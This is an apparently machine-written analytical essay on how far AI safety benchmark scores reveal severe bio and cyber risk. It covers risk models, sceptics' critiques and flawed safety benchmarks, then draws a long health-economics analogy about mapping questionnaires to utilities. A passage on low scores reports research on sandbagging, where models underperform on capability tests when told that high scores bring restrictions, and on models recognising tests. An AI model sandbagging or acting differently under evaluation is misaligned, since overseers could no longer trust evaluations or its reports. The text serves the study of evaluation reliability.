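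The hypothetical trial would directly measure only one change in the table, the rise from 1% to 11% among graduates. The others are judgements, including the assumption that graduates become twice as likely to try. The number of people who could do the laboratory work without being stopped rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are much less likely to try than the trained biologists. Parry and colleagues' forecasters also expected outbreak risk to rise by a smaller factor than laboratory success.

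The uncertainty in Righetti's estimates of expected annual deaths is far larger than the effect of AI. The 90% range with AI is 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250, and much of it overlaps the range without AI, which is 146 to 35,000. A good part of this spread comes from uncertainty about the death toll of a single epidemic, which ranges from 100,000 to 10 million and which no test of an AI model would narrow.

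### When the damage has a heavy tail

An invented example shows why the damage factor matters so much. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, or 2,000 in total. Phishing works in 10% of them, the malware step succeeds in 25% of those, and 20% of the remaining attacks reach their goal. That makes 2,000 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 10 successful attacks a year. If each does $2 million of damage on average, the expected loss is $20 million a year.

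Suppose an AI model raises the chance of success at the malware step from 25% to 35%, the largest increase the pilot's experts thought the models of early 2025 might cause. The number of successful attacks rises to 14 and the expected loss to $28 million. Both increase by 40%, and would do so whatever the other numbers were, provided the model changes nothing else. Estimating the relative increase therefore requires much less knowledge than estimating the loss in dollars.

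Even the relative claim fails if the factors influence each other. If better odds of success also attracted 40% more attempts, the expected loss would almost double, to $39 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

Very different patterns of damage can have the same average of $2 million. Suppose every successful attack costs at least $1 million, and the chance that it costs more than *x* million dollars is 1/*x*ᵃ. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution and often use it for losses where a few events dominate the total. The smaller the exponent *a*, the heavier the upper tail. The average damage is *a*/(*a* − 1) million dollars if *a* is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

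| | *a* = 2 | *a* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median damage per attack | $1.4 million | $1.9 million |
| Average damage per attack | $2 million | $11 million |
| Attacks that cost over $1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected annual loss, malware step at 25% | $20 million | $110 million |
| Expected annual loss, malware step at 35% | $28 million | $154 million |

The AI model multiplies the expected loss by 1.4. Changing the exponent multiplies it by 5.5, although the median attack costs only half a million dollars more. If a regulator tolerated an expected loss of up to $50 million a year, the risk would be acceptable in the left-hand column and unacceptable in the right-hand one, with or without the AI model, so the benchmark score would not affect the decision.

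Real losses can't grow without limit, but capping each loss at $100 billion only lowers the right-hand average from $11 million to about $7.8 million, which is still almost four times the left-hand average.

Records of past incidents would only partly help an analyst choose between the columns. About 1 attack in 13 costs more than $10 million in the right-hand column, compared with 1 in 100 in the left-hand column. A decade or two of good records might reveal that difference. But half of the expected loss in the right-hand column comes from attacks that cost over $1 billion, and with ten successful attacks a year, an attack that large would occur about every 200 years. To account for such attacks, the analyst has to assume that the pattern among ordinary losses continues far beyond the largest loss on record.

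SaferAI's experts estimate how damage would change with benchmark performance, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures damage. Murray and colleagues say their experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average damage and leave out how much individual attacks vary. They expect this to understate the total risk when losses have a heavy tail, and recommend modelling the tail separately. They also fit each damage estimate with a curve that has a fixed maximum, so the simulation can't produce a larger loss. Even with these limits, a minority of very high values in the ransomware scenario pulled the average loss simulated from the human experts' estimates above the middle half of the simulated losses.

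## The view that scores say little about severe harm

A risk model like SaferAI's can use a test score only if the score measures something attackers need. Sceptics doubt that most scores do. Some think high scores exaggerate the danger because the tests leave out the hardest parts of causing harm. Others think low scores are falsely reassuring because a model can fail a test and still be dangerous. Both groups can be right about the same test if some models pass it but couldn't help an attacker, while others fail it but could.

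### High scores and untested laboratory work

In June 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers a low score on these benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little risk, but calls a high score "highly ambiguous".

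One reason is that the questions differ from the problems an attacker would face. In ProtocolQA, for instance, models must find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, whereas an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, often resemble a science quiz, possibly because its designers wanted to help developers remove such knowledge from models. Epoch AI finds the VCT much more informative than either, but still hesitates to infer uplift from it.

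*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a more basic flaw in some tests that use genetic sequences, which is that models can solve some of the tasks from simple features such as sequence length. The same benchmark may therefore measure one model's grasp of biology and another's ability to spot a trivial pattern.

High scores also become less informative as more harmless models get them. Suppose 10% of models can give dangerous help, and 90% of those models score high. If only 5% of harmless models score high, a high-scoring model has a 67% chance of being dangerous. If 60% of harmless models score high, the chance is 14%, only slightly above the 10% for all models.

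Epoch AI identifies two physical obstacles that the companies' tests mostly missed. One is somatic tacit knowledge, the manual skill people learn by doing experiments. The other is access to a well-equipped virology laboratory, which is expensive and hard to get without being noticed.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the history of weapons programmes to argue that these obstacles are large. A Soviet facility in Kazakhstan received samples and extensive protocols for an anthrax weapon but took five years to produce it. Its staff lacked essential know-how until the weapon's designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the protocol to local equipment, expertise and conditions took three more years of experiments.

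Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that instructions from an AI model have the same limits as those protocols. They leave out skills that people can't put into words, and a novice wouldn't notice the errors in them. Some knowledge is also spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. Most assessments cover only whether AI could help someone design a biological agent, but turning an agent into a weapon takes many further steps, each with its own skills.

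However, the Soviet staff had documents but no assistant that could answer questions and look at photographs. They also had to mass-produce anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person, while someone releasing a contagious virus might need to produce far less. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports similar difficulties with the Soviet smallpox weapon, which was contagious.

Epoch AI thinks sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill. Virologists consider it important but don't single it out as the main obstacle, and Epoch AI adds that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. The sceptics' objection is therefore strongest for beginners. The one large laboratory trial so far is consistent with this, since few of the novices with AI models completed the core tasks.

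The companies' other tests were even harder for outsiders to judge than the benchmarks. In one trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be five times that, or 125%. Anthropic had not published the scale, so Epoch AI couldn't tell whether such a score was possible.

### Low scores and the assumptions behind them

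*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the opposite error. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They write that developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. If the model fails, developers infer that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to release.

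Inferring from a low score that a model can't help cause severe harm depends on three assumptions. Evaluators must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, and they must have brought out everything it can do. Success at the proxy task must also be necessary for success at the dangerous one. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can exploit software flaws to break into a company. A model that fails might still help a criminal trick an employee into revealing a password. Evaluators would then be wrong to conclude from an accurate low score that the model can't help with a break-in.

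Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators can study what human attackers need, and test a version of the model without safety training while the public gets only a monitored version. For a model that acts on its own, they see no current way to justify the assumptions, because it might find a route to harm that no human had considered and that doesn't require the tested skill.

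Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Developers look for precursor capabilities, simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For this to work, the precursor has to come first, and developers have to run a test after it appears but before the dangerous ability does. Suppose a developer tests whenever the computing power used for training has quadrupled. If the precursor appears at 1.5 times the computing power of the last test and the dangerous ability at 3 times, the developer will find both at the next test. Barnett and Thiergart say no method can predict the size of the gap between the two.

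Bengio and colleagues give some evidence that evaluators miss abilities in practice. Outside groups have reportedly used better scaffolds and found that some models were better at hacking than pre-release tests had shown.

A low score can also mislead because the model behaves differently in tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use. Some experiments found what evaluators call sandbagging, where models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

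Adding questions to the test doesn't correct this kind of error. If a model could answer 80% of the questions but answers only 30% when it recognises a test, a thousand questions will give a very precise estimate of the 30%, not the 80%. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, in which case low scores would become less reassuring as models improve.

So far the evidence of sandbagging comes mostly from artificial settings, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the behaviour may not carry over to real use. New tests designed to catch it have reduced it but not eliminated it. Sandbagging can't explain a high score, so it matters little for the biology question sets that the best models already pass, and more for harder tests that they still fail.

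### Flaws in safety benchmarks

Reviews of published benchmarks show that many weren't built to measure severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Test only known risks with preset triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Use isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
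| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

A pass/fail rate can hide how harmful a model's failures are. Suppose two models each fail 20 of 1,000 prompts, a failure rate of 2%. One insults the user 20 times, and the other gives 20 sets of usable instructions for an attack.

Yu and colleagues also describe a "proxy of a proxy", in which designers first reduce a broad idea such as safety to a set of prompts, and then reduce the model's answers to a number. Halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users, and hardly anyone has checked how such scores relate to harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives a biological example, in which a language model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its protein designs were.

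To allow for such gaps, Yu and colleagues suggest treating failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in real use. But a benchmark made of hostile prompts can exaggerate how often a model fails. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of such prompts, and one real prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, about one real query in 50,000 will get a harmful answer. Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting for how common such prompts are, and show that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in estimated risk after this adjustment.

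The review examined how researchers built the benchmarks and did not compare scores with later harm. Many of its examples concern bias, toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It therefore gives good reason to distrust a general "safety score" as a measure of severe risk, but it is weaker evidence against tests of specific dangerous skills, such as the VCT.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a flaw in how one benchmark calculates its score. R-Judge gives a model 571 records of what AI agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

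F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives it an F1 of 0.690 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527), even though it can't distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested had lower F1 scores, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish the two to some degree.

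Balanced accuracy easily fixes this flaw. It averages accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe records, so giving the same answer every time scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

Choosing a different benchmark can also reverse a ranking. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. Since rankings can disagree, developers can't substitute one score for another. Wang and colleagues stress that this disagreement doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid, because they test different behaviours.

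The audit also shows how easily a small sample can suggest a relationship that isn't there. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64, but among all 18 the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model samples from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. SecureBio's plan to calibrate benchmarks with a few uplift studies faces the same problem, since trials with seven different models would cost many millions of dollars and could still produce a misleading mapping from benchmark scores to uplift.

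These benchmarks measure whether models recognise or avoid harmful actions, not how much the models could help a skilled attacker. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with other tests and say that those tests don't estimate real-world harm either.

Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment closer to real use. Models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed similar. Such errors can seriously hurt individuals, but on a much smaller scale than an epidemic.

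### Doubts that point in both directions

A test that measures risk poorly may give scores that are too high or too low. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) also criticise current benchmarks, but they conclude that assessors underestimate the danger. They argue that tacit knowledge, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the main obstacle, matters less than assessors assume. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

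Their argument also has gaps. Making explosives requires different skills from growing viruses, and accurate guidance in a conversation doesn't show that a beginner could follow it in a laboratory. Readers who already think laboratory skill is the main obstacle will probably find the Soviet history more convincing, and others will prefer the Norwegian case, but the benchmark scores can't show which group is right.

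Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether biological evaluations overestimate or underestimate risk. They say hacking tests can err in both directions. Leaked answers can inflate a score, but a score can also be too low, because a model that completes nine steps out of ten might get no credit even if a human partner could easily do the last one.

An expert who stops trusting a benchmark should therefore return to the estimate they would have made without it. If the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic survey decided that the VCT was meaningless, they would have reason to lower their estimate from 1.5% a year back to 0.3%, but not below that.

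Scores would carry no information about severe harm only if dangerous and harmless models were equally likely to get any given score. None of these critics shows that, and Epoch AI thinks anyone who considers tacit knowledge an obstacle should be more concerned when models do well on questions about it.

### What sceptics would accept as evidence

Epoch AI wants uplift studies in real laboratories, perhaps every six months. It warns that these could overestimate uplift if the task is too simple or the laboratory comes fully equipped, and underestimate it if the participants are less determined than real attackers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that researchers observe scientists who use AI in their experiments and record what the scientists achieve and where they get stuck. This would show what trained people gain from AI, but little about what beginners gain.

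Barnett and Thiergart ask developers to publish and justify their assumptions for outside experts to review. Developers could also build a record of successful forecasts, though they may not have enough generations of models to do so before a dangerous one appears.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers show that a harmless task predicts performance on other, similar tasks before they use it as a proxy for a dangerous one. It suggests requiring an R² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction. At 0.25, the squared prediction error is a quarter smaller than it would be from always guessing the average, so the typical error is only 13% smaller. This is a low standard, and a proxy that meets it on harmless tasks could still fail to predict performance on the dangerous one.

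Companies and governments have to make decisions before any of this evidence is available, and the sceptics disagree about what they should do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes regulation as a first response, because rules based on worst cases can obstruct useful research and waste money. Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators halt the development of high-risk systems if developers can't justify their assumptions. They think developers can't currently justify several of these assumptions, so a strict version of their rule would stop such development whatever the scores were.

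Epoch AI takes a position between these views. It found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but largely supported Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company could no longer rule this out. Anthropic could relax those safeguards if a good trial later showed that the model gives amateurs little help, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) can't recall them if a trial shows that it helps a lot.

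## Does a conversion that is right on average hold for the worst cases?

Health economists have been converting easily collected scores into the outcome they care about since the late 1990s. Unlike AI evaluators, they have both the score and the outcome for thousands of patients, so they can check their predictions at every level of severity. Their formulas usually get the average health of a group about right, but tend to predict much better health for the sickest patients than those patients report.

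### How questionnaires become utilities

NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth paying for, compares treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they provide. Analysts calculate QALYs by multiplying the time spent in a state of health by its utility, a number for how good that state is. Four years at a utility of 0.5 count as two QALYs.

NICE prefers utilities from a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients report no problems, some problems or extreme problems in each of five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. That gives 3⁵ = 243 states. Researchers derived a UK utility for each state from the preferences of a sample of the public. Full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0. The worst state, with extreme problems in all five areas, has a utility of −0.594, which means people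 considered it worse than death.

Many clinical trials don't include the EQ-5D. A cancer trial may instead use the QLQ-C30, whose 30 questions cover symptoms such as nausea and fatigue but don't produce a utility. Analysts then estimate the missing utilities with a mapping. Longworth and Rowen (2011), in *The Use of Mapping Methods to Estimate Health State Utility Values*, report that 27% of the cost-effectiveness analyses in NICE appraisals from 2004 to 2008 used a mapping. They call mapping second best to asking the patients directly.

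To make a mapping, researchers find a group of patients who completed both questionnaires at the same time and fit an equation of the form

utility = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + error

where each *x* is a questionnaire score. The usual method, linear regression, picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Analysts then put the scores from their own trial into the equation.

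Researchers often judge these equations by their mean error, the average difference between predicted and actual utilities. This is a very weak test because linear regression forces the mean error to zero among the patients used to fit the equation, however inaccurate the equation is for some of them. Predictions that are too high cancel out those that are too low. The mean absolute error ignores the direction of each error, so errors don't cancel, but it still averages the few sick patients together with the many healthier ones.

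*A review of studies mapping (or cross walking) from non-preference based measures* (Brazier, Yang and Tsuchiya, 2008) covered 28 studies with 119 models. Only a few of the studies had checked how errors varied with severity. In one of them, the mean absolute error was at most 0.11 for patients with utilities above 0.7 and more than 0.30 for all patients with lower utilities.

Checking errors by severity has become more common but is still not routine. *An updated systematic review of studies mapping (or cross walking) measures* (Mukuria, Rowen and colleagues, 2019) found 233 mapping functions published between 2007 and 2018. Researchers reported an overall error measure for 82% of them but broke the errors down by severity for only 39%.

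### Errors among the sickest patients

In one of the largest checks, *Mapping SF-36 onto the EQ-5D index*, Rowen, Brazier and Roberts (2009) had 25,783 complete sets of answers from inpatients and 7,465 from outpatients in Cardiff. They predicted EQ-5D utility from the SF-36, a general health questionnaire that gives scores from 0 to 100 in eight areas. They also tested older formulas, including one by Franks and colleagues that uses a shorter version of the SF-36. The table shows the average error of two formulas among the inpatients.

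| Actual utility | Rowen's best formula | Franks's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0.26 too high | 0.25 too high |
| 0 to 0.249 | 0.22 too high | 0.14 too high |
| 0.25 to 0.499 | 0.19 too high | 0.06 too high |
| 0.5 to 0.699 | 0.07 too low | 0.20 too low |
| 0.7 to 0.799 | 0.02 too high | 0.10 too low |
| 0.8 to 0.899 | 0.03 too low | 0.17 too low |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.09 too low | 0.15 too low |
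| All patients | 0.00 | 0.10 too low |

Rowen's formula has no error on average, but it gives patients in states worse than death a utility that is 0.26 too high. Only 17% of the patients had a utility below 0.5, so small underestimates for the rest were enough to cancel out the overestimates.

Rowen's formula is more accurate overall, with a mean absolute error of 0.127 compared with 0.178 for Franks's. But Franks's formula is clearly more accurate for patients with utilities between 0 and 0.5, because it generally predicts lower utilities. For most patients, those predictions are too low.

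Rowen and colleagues also checked whether the relationship between the two questionnaires held across settings and diseases. The coefficients differed between inpatients and outpatients and between groups such as cancer and heart patients, but the predictions differed only slightly. A mapping can therefore transfer well from one group of patients to another and still predict poorly for the sickest patients in each.

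How well a mapping predicts even an average depends on who is in the group. Rowen and colleagues cite a study that predicted average utilities for 63 groups of patients. For the sickest groups, those with an actual average below 0.175, the predictions were off by 0.285 on average. A formula fitted mostly to people in moderate health predicts the average for similar people better than the average for very sick people.

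Versteegh, Rowen and colleagues (2010), in *Mapping onto Eq-5 D for patients in poor health*, found the same pattern in three other samples, of patients with multiple myeloma (a blood cancer), non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and arthritis. The formulas for the cancer patients used the QLQ-C30, and those for the arthritis patients used the Health Assessment Questionnaire (HAQ), which asks about everyday physical tasks. One QLQ-C30 formula, which McKenzie and van der Pol had fitted to 199 people with oesophageal cancer, came within 0.04 of the lymphoma patients' average utility at all eight measurements. But every formula tested overpredicted utility for patients whose actual utility was below about 0.5.

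In *Mapping analysis to predict EQ-5D-5 L utility values*, Martín-Fernández, Morey-Montalvo and colleagues (2020) later used the newer version of the EQ-5D, which has five levels of severity instead of three. They fitted four types of model to data from Spanish patients with hip or knee arthritis and tested them on the same patients six months later. The best models had a mean absolute error of about 0.11, and predictions were again less precise for patients in worse health. This supports the general finding that accuracy falls with severity, but it doesn't by itself show that predictions for the sickest patients were too high.

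### How much of this is shrinkage

Even the best possible formula would give the sickest patients predictions that are too high on average, because a questionnaire measures health imperfectly. Many patients in terrible health will have given answers that make them look somewhat better than they are, and the formula uses only those answers.

Suppose the proxy score *x* and the outcome *y* both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.7. High values of *y* are severe. The best prediction of *y* is then 0.7*x*, which has these properties:

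- The average prediction is 0, exactly the average outcome.
- Cases with a true outcome of 3 have an average proxy score of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Their average prediction is 0.7 × 2.1 = 1.47, less than half the true value.
- A prediction exceeds 3 only if the proxy score exceeds 3/0.7 = 4.29, which happens in about 1 case in 110,000. The outcome itself exceeds 3 in about 1 case in 740.

A regulator who intervened only when the predicted outcome was above 3 would miss more than 99% of the cases where the real outcome was above 3.

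The formula is still perfectly calibrated, because the average outcome at every proxy score matches the prediction. Cases with a score of 2.1, for example, have an average outcome of 1.47, as predicted. The large error appears only after sorting the cases by their true outcome, which nobody knows when using the formula. If errors remain after sorting the cases by proxy score instead, the formula is predicting the wrong average at those scores, and a better formula could remove those errors.

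The Cardiff results are grouped by patients' actual utility, so they mix the two kinds of error. A rough calculation suggests that shrinkage accounts for much of the overprediction. Rowen's best formula explained 71% of the variation in utility, so its predictions should lie, on average, about 71% as far from the overall mean of 0.68 as the true values do. For a patient with a utility of 0.125, in the middle of the second-lowest band, the expected prediction is 0.68 − 0.71 × (0.68 − 0.125), or about 0.29, which is 0.16 too high. The actual overprediction in that band was 0.22. The calculation is only approximate because it assumes equal shrinkage along the whole scale.

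Longworth and Rowen advised analysts to report errors for separate bands of actual EQ-5D utility, which makes even a perfectly calibrated formula look biased. *Mapping to Estimate Health State Utilities* (Wailoo, Hernandez Alava and Pudney, 2023), which replaced their document, instead recommends grouping patients by the clinical measure used to make the prediction.

Wailoo and colleagues add that predictions always vary less than real data, and that this doesn't matter for most cost-effectiveness analyses because they need only the average for each state of health. It matters for estimating how many people are in very poor health. An analyst can restore the missing variation by adding a random amount to each prediction. In the example above, outcomes vary around their predictions with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71. If the random amounts have this same standard deviation,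 the simulated outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 again, and about 1 in 740 exceeds 3, as in reality.

The simulation produces the right number of extreme cases but doesn't show which cases are extreme. Cases with a true outcome of 3 have an average simulated value of only 1.47. For decisions about a particular case, the chance that the outcome exceeds the limit, here 3, is more useful. With a proxy score of 3, the predicted outcome is 2.1, but the chance that the real outcome exceeds 3 is about 10%. With a proxy score of 0, that chance is about 1 in 75,000. A regulator who compared the prediction of 2.1 with the limit would conclude that the case was safe, but a 10% chance of exceeding the limit might well justify precautions.

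These probabilities depend on outcomes following the bell curve far from the average, where there are few cases to check it against. They also depend on outcomes varying by the same amount around every prediction. If outcomes vary more at high scores, the chance of exceeding the limit will be higher than calculated.

### A misfit that better formulas could reduce

Versteegh and colleagues sorted patients by questionnaire score, which makes it possible to distinguish misfit from shrinkage. They wanted a warning sign for analysts who have no EQ-5D data. Almost everyone with a utility below about 0.5 reports an extreme problem in at least one area, so they looked for questionnaire scores at which such problems were common.

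For the QLQ-C30, Versteegh and colleagues used the average of the functioning scales, where 100 means no limitation. About 86% of patients with an average below 45 had at least one extreme problem on the EQ-5D. On the HAQ, where higher scores mean more disability, 72% of patients scoring above 2 out of 3 had at least one such problem. Versteegh and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. A QLQ-C30 average above the cut-off did not guarantee good health, since a patient with an average of 70 could have a utility anywhere from 0.21 to 1.

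They then fitted a separate formula to the myeloma patients who scored below 45 and tested it on the lymphoma patients who also scored below 45. The table compares this formula with McKenzie and van der Pol's standard formula.

| Measurement | Patients | Actual average utility | Standard formula | Separate formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Second | 17 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
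| Third | 16 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 13 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Shrinkage can't explain the standard formula's errors here, because the researchers chose the patients by their questionnaire scores rather than their actual utility. A well-fitted formula would have got these averages right. The formula may have erred partly because McKenzie and van der Pol's patients had a different cancer, but it predicted the average for all lymphoma patients well.

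The separate formula was much closer, but by the fourth measurement it was still 0.11 too high. The samples are tiny, and Versteegh and colleagues didn't trust the results of the last four measurements, when fewer than eight patients were below the cut-off. One patient also seems to have filled in the EQ-5D wrongly, reporting perfect health while rating their health at 25 out of 100.

For arthritis, the researchers couldn't produce a usable separate formula. Only 18 patients scored above the HAQ cut-off, and none of the questionnaire scores predicted their utility reliably. Lowering the cut-off to 1.6 to include more patients didn't help.

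The errors can change funding decisions. Suppose a treatment costs £10,000 a year and raises a patient's utility from 0.07 to 0.70. The patient gains 0.63 QALYs a year, at about £16,000 per QALY. If a formula underestimates how ill the patient was, putting the starting utility at 0.31, but gets the final utility right, the gain appears to be only 0.39 QALYs and the treatment looks like worse value, at about £26,000 per QALY.

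Mapping can also make results look more certain than they are. In an example with five years of survival, Versteegh and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 2.64 to 3.31 QALYs from the patients' actual utilities, and 2.80 to 3.32 from the standard formula's predictions. The second interval is about a fifth narrower only because the predictions leave out much of the variation between patients.

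### Why formulas fail for the sickest

One cause is that samples contain few severe cases. In the arthritis sample, nobody reported extreme problems with mobility, and only 0.4% reported them with self-care. Dakin (2013) warns in *Review of studies mapping from quality of life or clinical measures* that samples of the general population may also contain too few people in poor health. Of the 121 mappings in her review, 17% used fewer than 200 observations in total.

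Predictions for severe cases are biased when the true relationship is curved but the model fits a straight line. Linear regression weights every patient equally, so the many people in moderate health largely determine the slope, and the line misses most of the severe cases on the same side. Having few severe cases makes the estimate less precise but doesn't by itself bias it. Adding squared scores lets the line curve, which reduced the overprediction for Cardiff patients with utilities below 0 from 0.34 to 0.27. Adding interactions between the eight scores as well reduced it only to 0.26.

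Questionnaires can also stop distinguishing among the sickest patients, which researchers call a floor effect. At least half of the Cardiff inpatients scored 0, the lowest possible, on the SF-36 measure of how far physical problems limit work and daily activities. Some of them may have had to give up a demanding job while others couldn't get out of bed, but they all got the same score. If patients' answers match on every question, even the best formula can only predict their average, which is too high for the worst-off among them.

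The EQ-5D scale itself drops sharply when any answer is extreme. A patient with moderate problems in all five areas has a UK utility of 0.52, while a patient with an extreme problem in one area and none in the other four has at most 0.56. A single extreme answer lowers utility nearly as much as five moderate ones, partly because the UK calculation subtracts an extra penalty if any answer is extreme.

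McKenzie and van der Pol's formula shows why a straight line has trouble with the worst cases. Each point of pain, on a scale from 0 to 100, lowers the predicted utility by the same 0.0024. For someone with no problems at all, the formula predicts 1.05, which is already above the maximum utility of 1. The worst possible pain with no other problem, an unlikely case that keeps the arithmetic simple, lowers the prediction by 0.24 to 0.81. If that person reported extreme pain on the EQ-5D, their utility couldn't be higher than 0.56.

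Rowen and colleagues tested how much the extra penalty matters by recalculating the UK utilities without it. The mean absolute error fell from 0.127 to 0.106, but the formulas still overpredicted utility for the sickest patients. In the worst state, the prediction was 0.63 too high. With US utilities, it was 0.38 too high, but the smaller error is partly expected because the US scale is shorter, ranging only from −0.11 to 1.

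Versteegh and colleagues found that real patients' utilities formed two clusters, one on each side of about 0.5, and showed that the penalty alone doesn't produce them. When they simulated 300 patients who were equally likely to give any answer, the utilities formed a single hump. Real patients rarely give extreme answers and often give the same few combinations. For example, six states accounted for more than half of the lymphoma observations. The clusters come both from the drop in the scale and from how few patients fall below it.

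Another cause is that the two questionnaires measure different things. Someone with crippling anxiety but healthy joints would do well on the HAQ and badly on the EQ-5D. The reverse also happens. Versteegh and colleagues note that the worst HAQ scores tend to go with a utility near 0.1 rather than the lowest possible value, because many people who can hardly use their hands or legs don't have extreme problems in every other area.

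Differences in content also weaken the correlation, which increases shrinkage. Brazier and colleagues report that a questionnaire on overactive bladder explained 17% of the variation in another utility scale, the SF-6D. If both followed a bell curve, patients whose true utility was three standard deviations from the mean would have predictions only about half a standard deviation from it on average (0.17 × 3).

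A study of the SF-6D also suggests that overprediction isn't inevitable. The study, cited by Versteegh and colleagues, predicted SF-6D utility from a sleep questionnaire. Its errors were again larger for people in poor health, but its predictions were not systematically too high. This fits the idea that the EQ-5D's sudden drop causes much of the one-sided error. But it is one study with a different questionnaire, and the result may depend on how its researchers grouped patients, since sorting them by true utility should reveal at least some shrinkage.

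### Repairing the formulas

Using one formula above a cut-off and another below it accounts for the bend in the relationship. When Versteegh and colleagues applied their pair of formulas to all lymphoma patients, the typical error fell by only about 0.02, and the predicted averages hardly changed. The sickest patients were too small a share of the total for a large improvement in their predictions to show. Someone judging the pair by overall accuracy might therefore decide it wasn't worth using.

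The separate formula also had drawbacks. Its coefficients were almost three times as uncertain as those of the formula for healthier patients. It used only five questions, about walking, staying in bed, needing help with daily care, pain and tension. Versteegh and colleagues warn that it may not work for cancers that affect people in other ways, such as by exhausting them.

Wailoo and colleagues (2023) conclude that linear regression is not appropriate for mapping to the EQ-5D, and they favour more flexible methods, especially mixture models. A mixture model treats patients as coming from two or more overlapping groups. It estimates an equation for each group and the probability that a patient with given scores belongs to it. They wrote the document for a research unit that NICE funds, but it isn't formal NICE guidance.

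Suppose the healthier group has an average utility of 0.7 and the sicker group 0.1. At a questionnaire score where 10% of patients are in the sicker group, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. At a worse score where 80% are in it, the prediction is 0.22. Predictions can fall steeply between those two scores without distorting the equation for people in moderate health. Under this model, a patient with a prediction of 0.22 probably has a utility near 0.1 but might have one near 0.7, and hardly anyone has a utility close to 0.22.

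Wailoo and colleagues report very good results from mixture models, provided researchers choose the number of groups and the predictors carefully. Small datasets often can't support these models. In one of their examples, the better of two models matched most of the distribution but didn't fully capture very poor health.

Another approach, response mapping, predicts the answer to each of the five EQ-5D questions and then looks up the utility. This reproduces the sudden drop automatically, but only if enough patients gave extreme answers. The arthritis sample would provide no data for predicting extreme mobility problems. In the Cardiff comparison, an earlier response mapping by Gray and colleagues overpredicted slightly less than Rowen's formula for patients with utilities below 0. Its overall mean absolute error was larger than the formula's, at 0.186, probably in part because it picks each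 answer at random from the predicted probabilities, which restores the spread but makes individual predictions less accurate.

### What this means for AI scores

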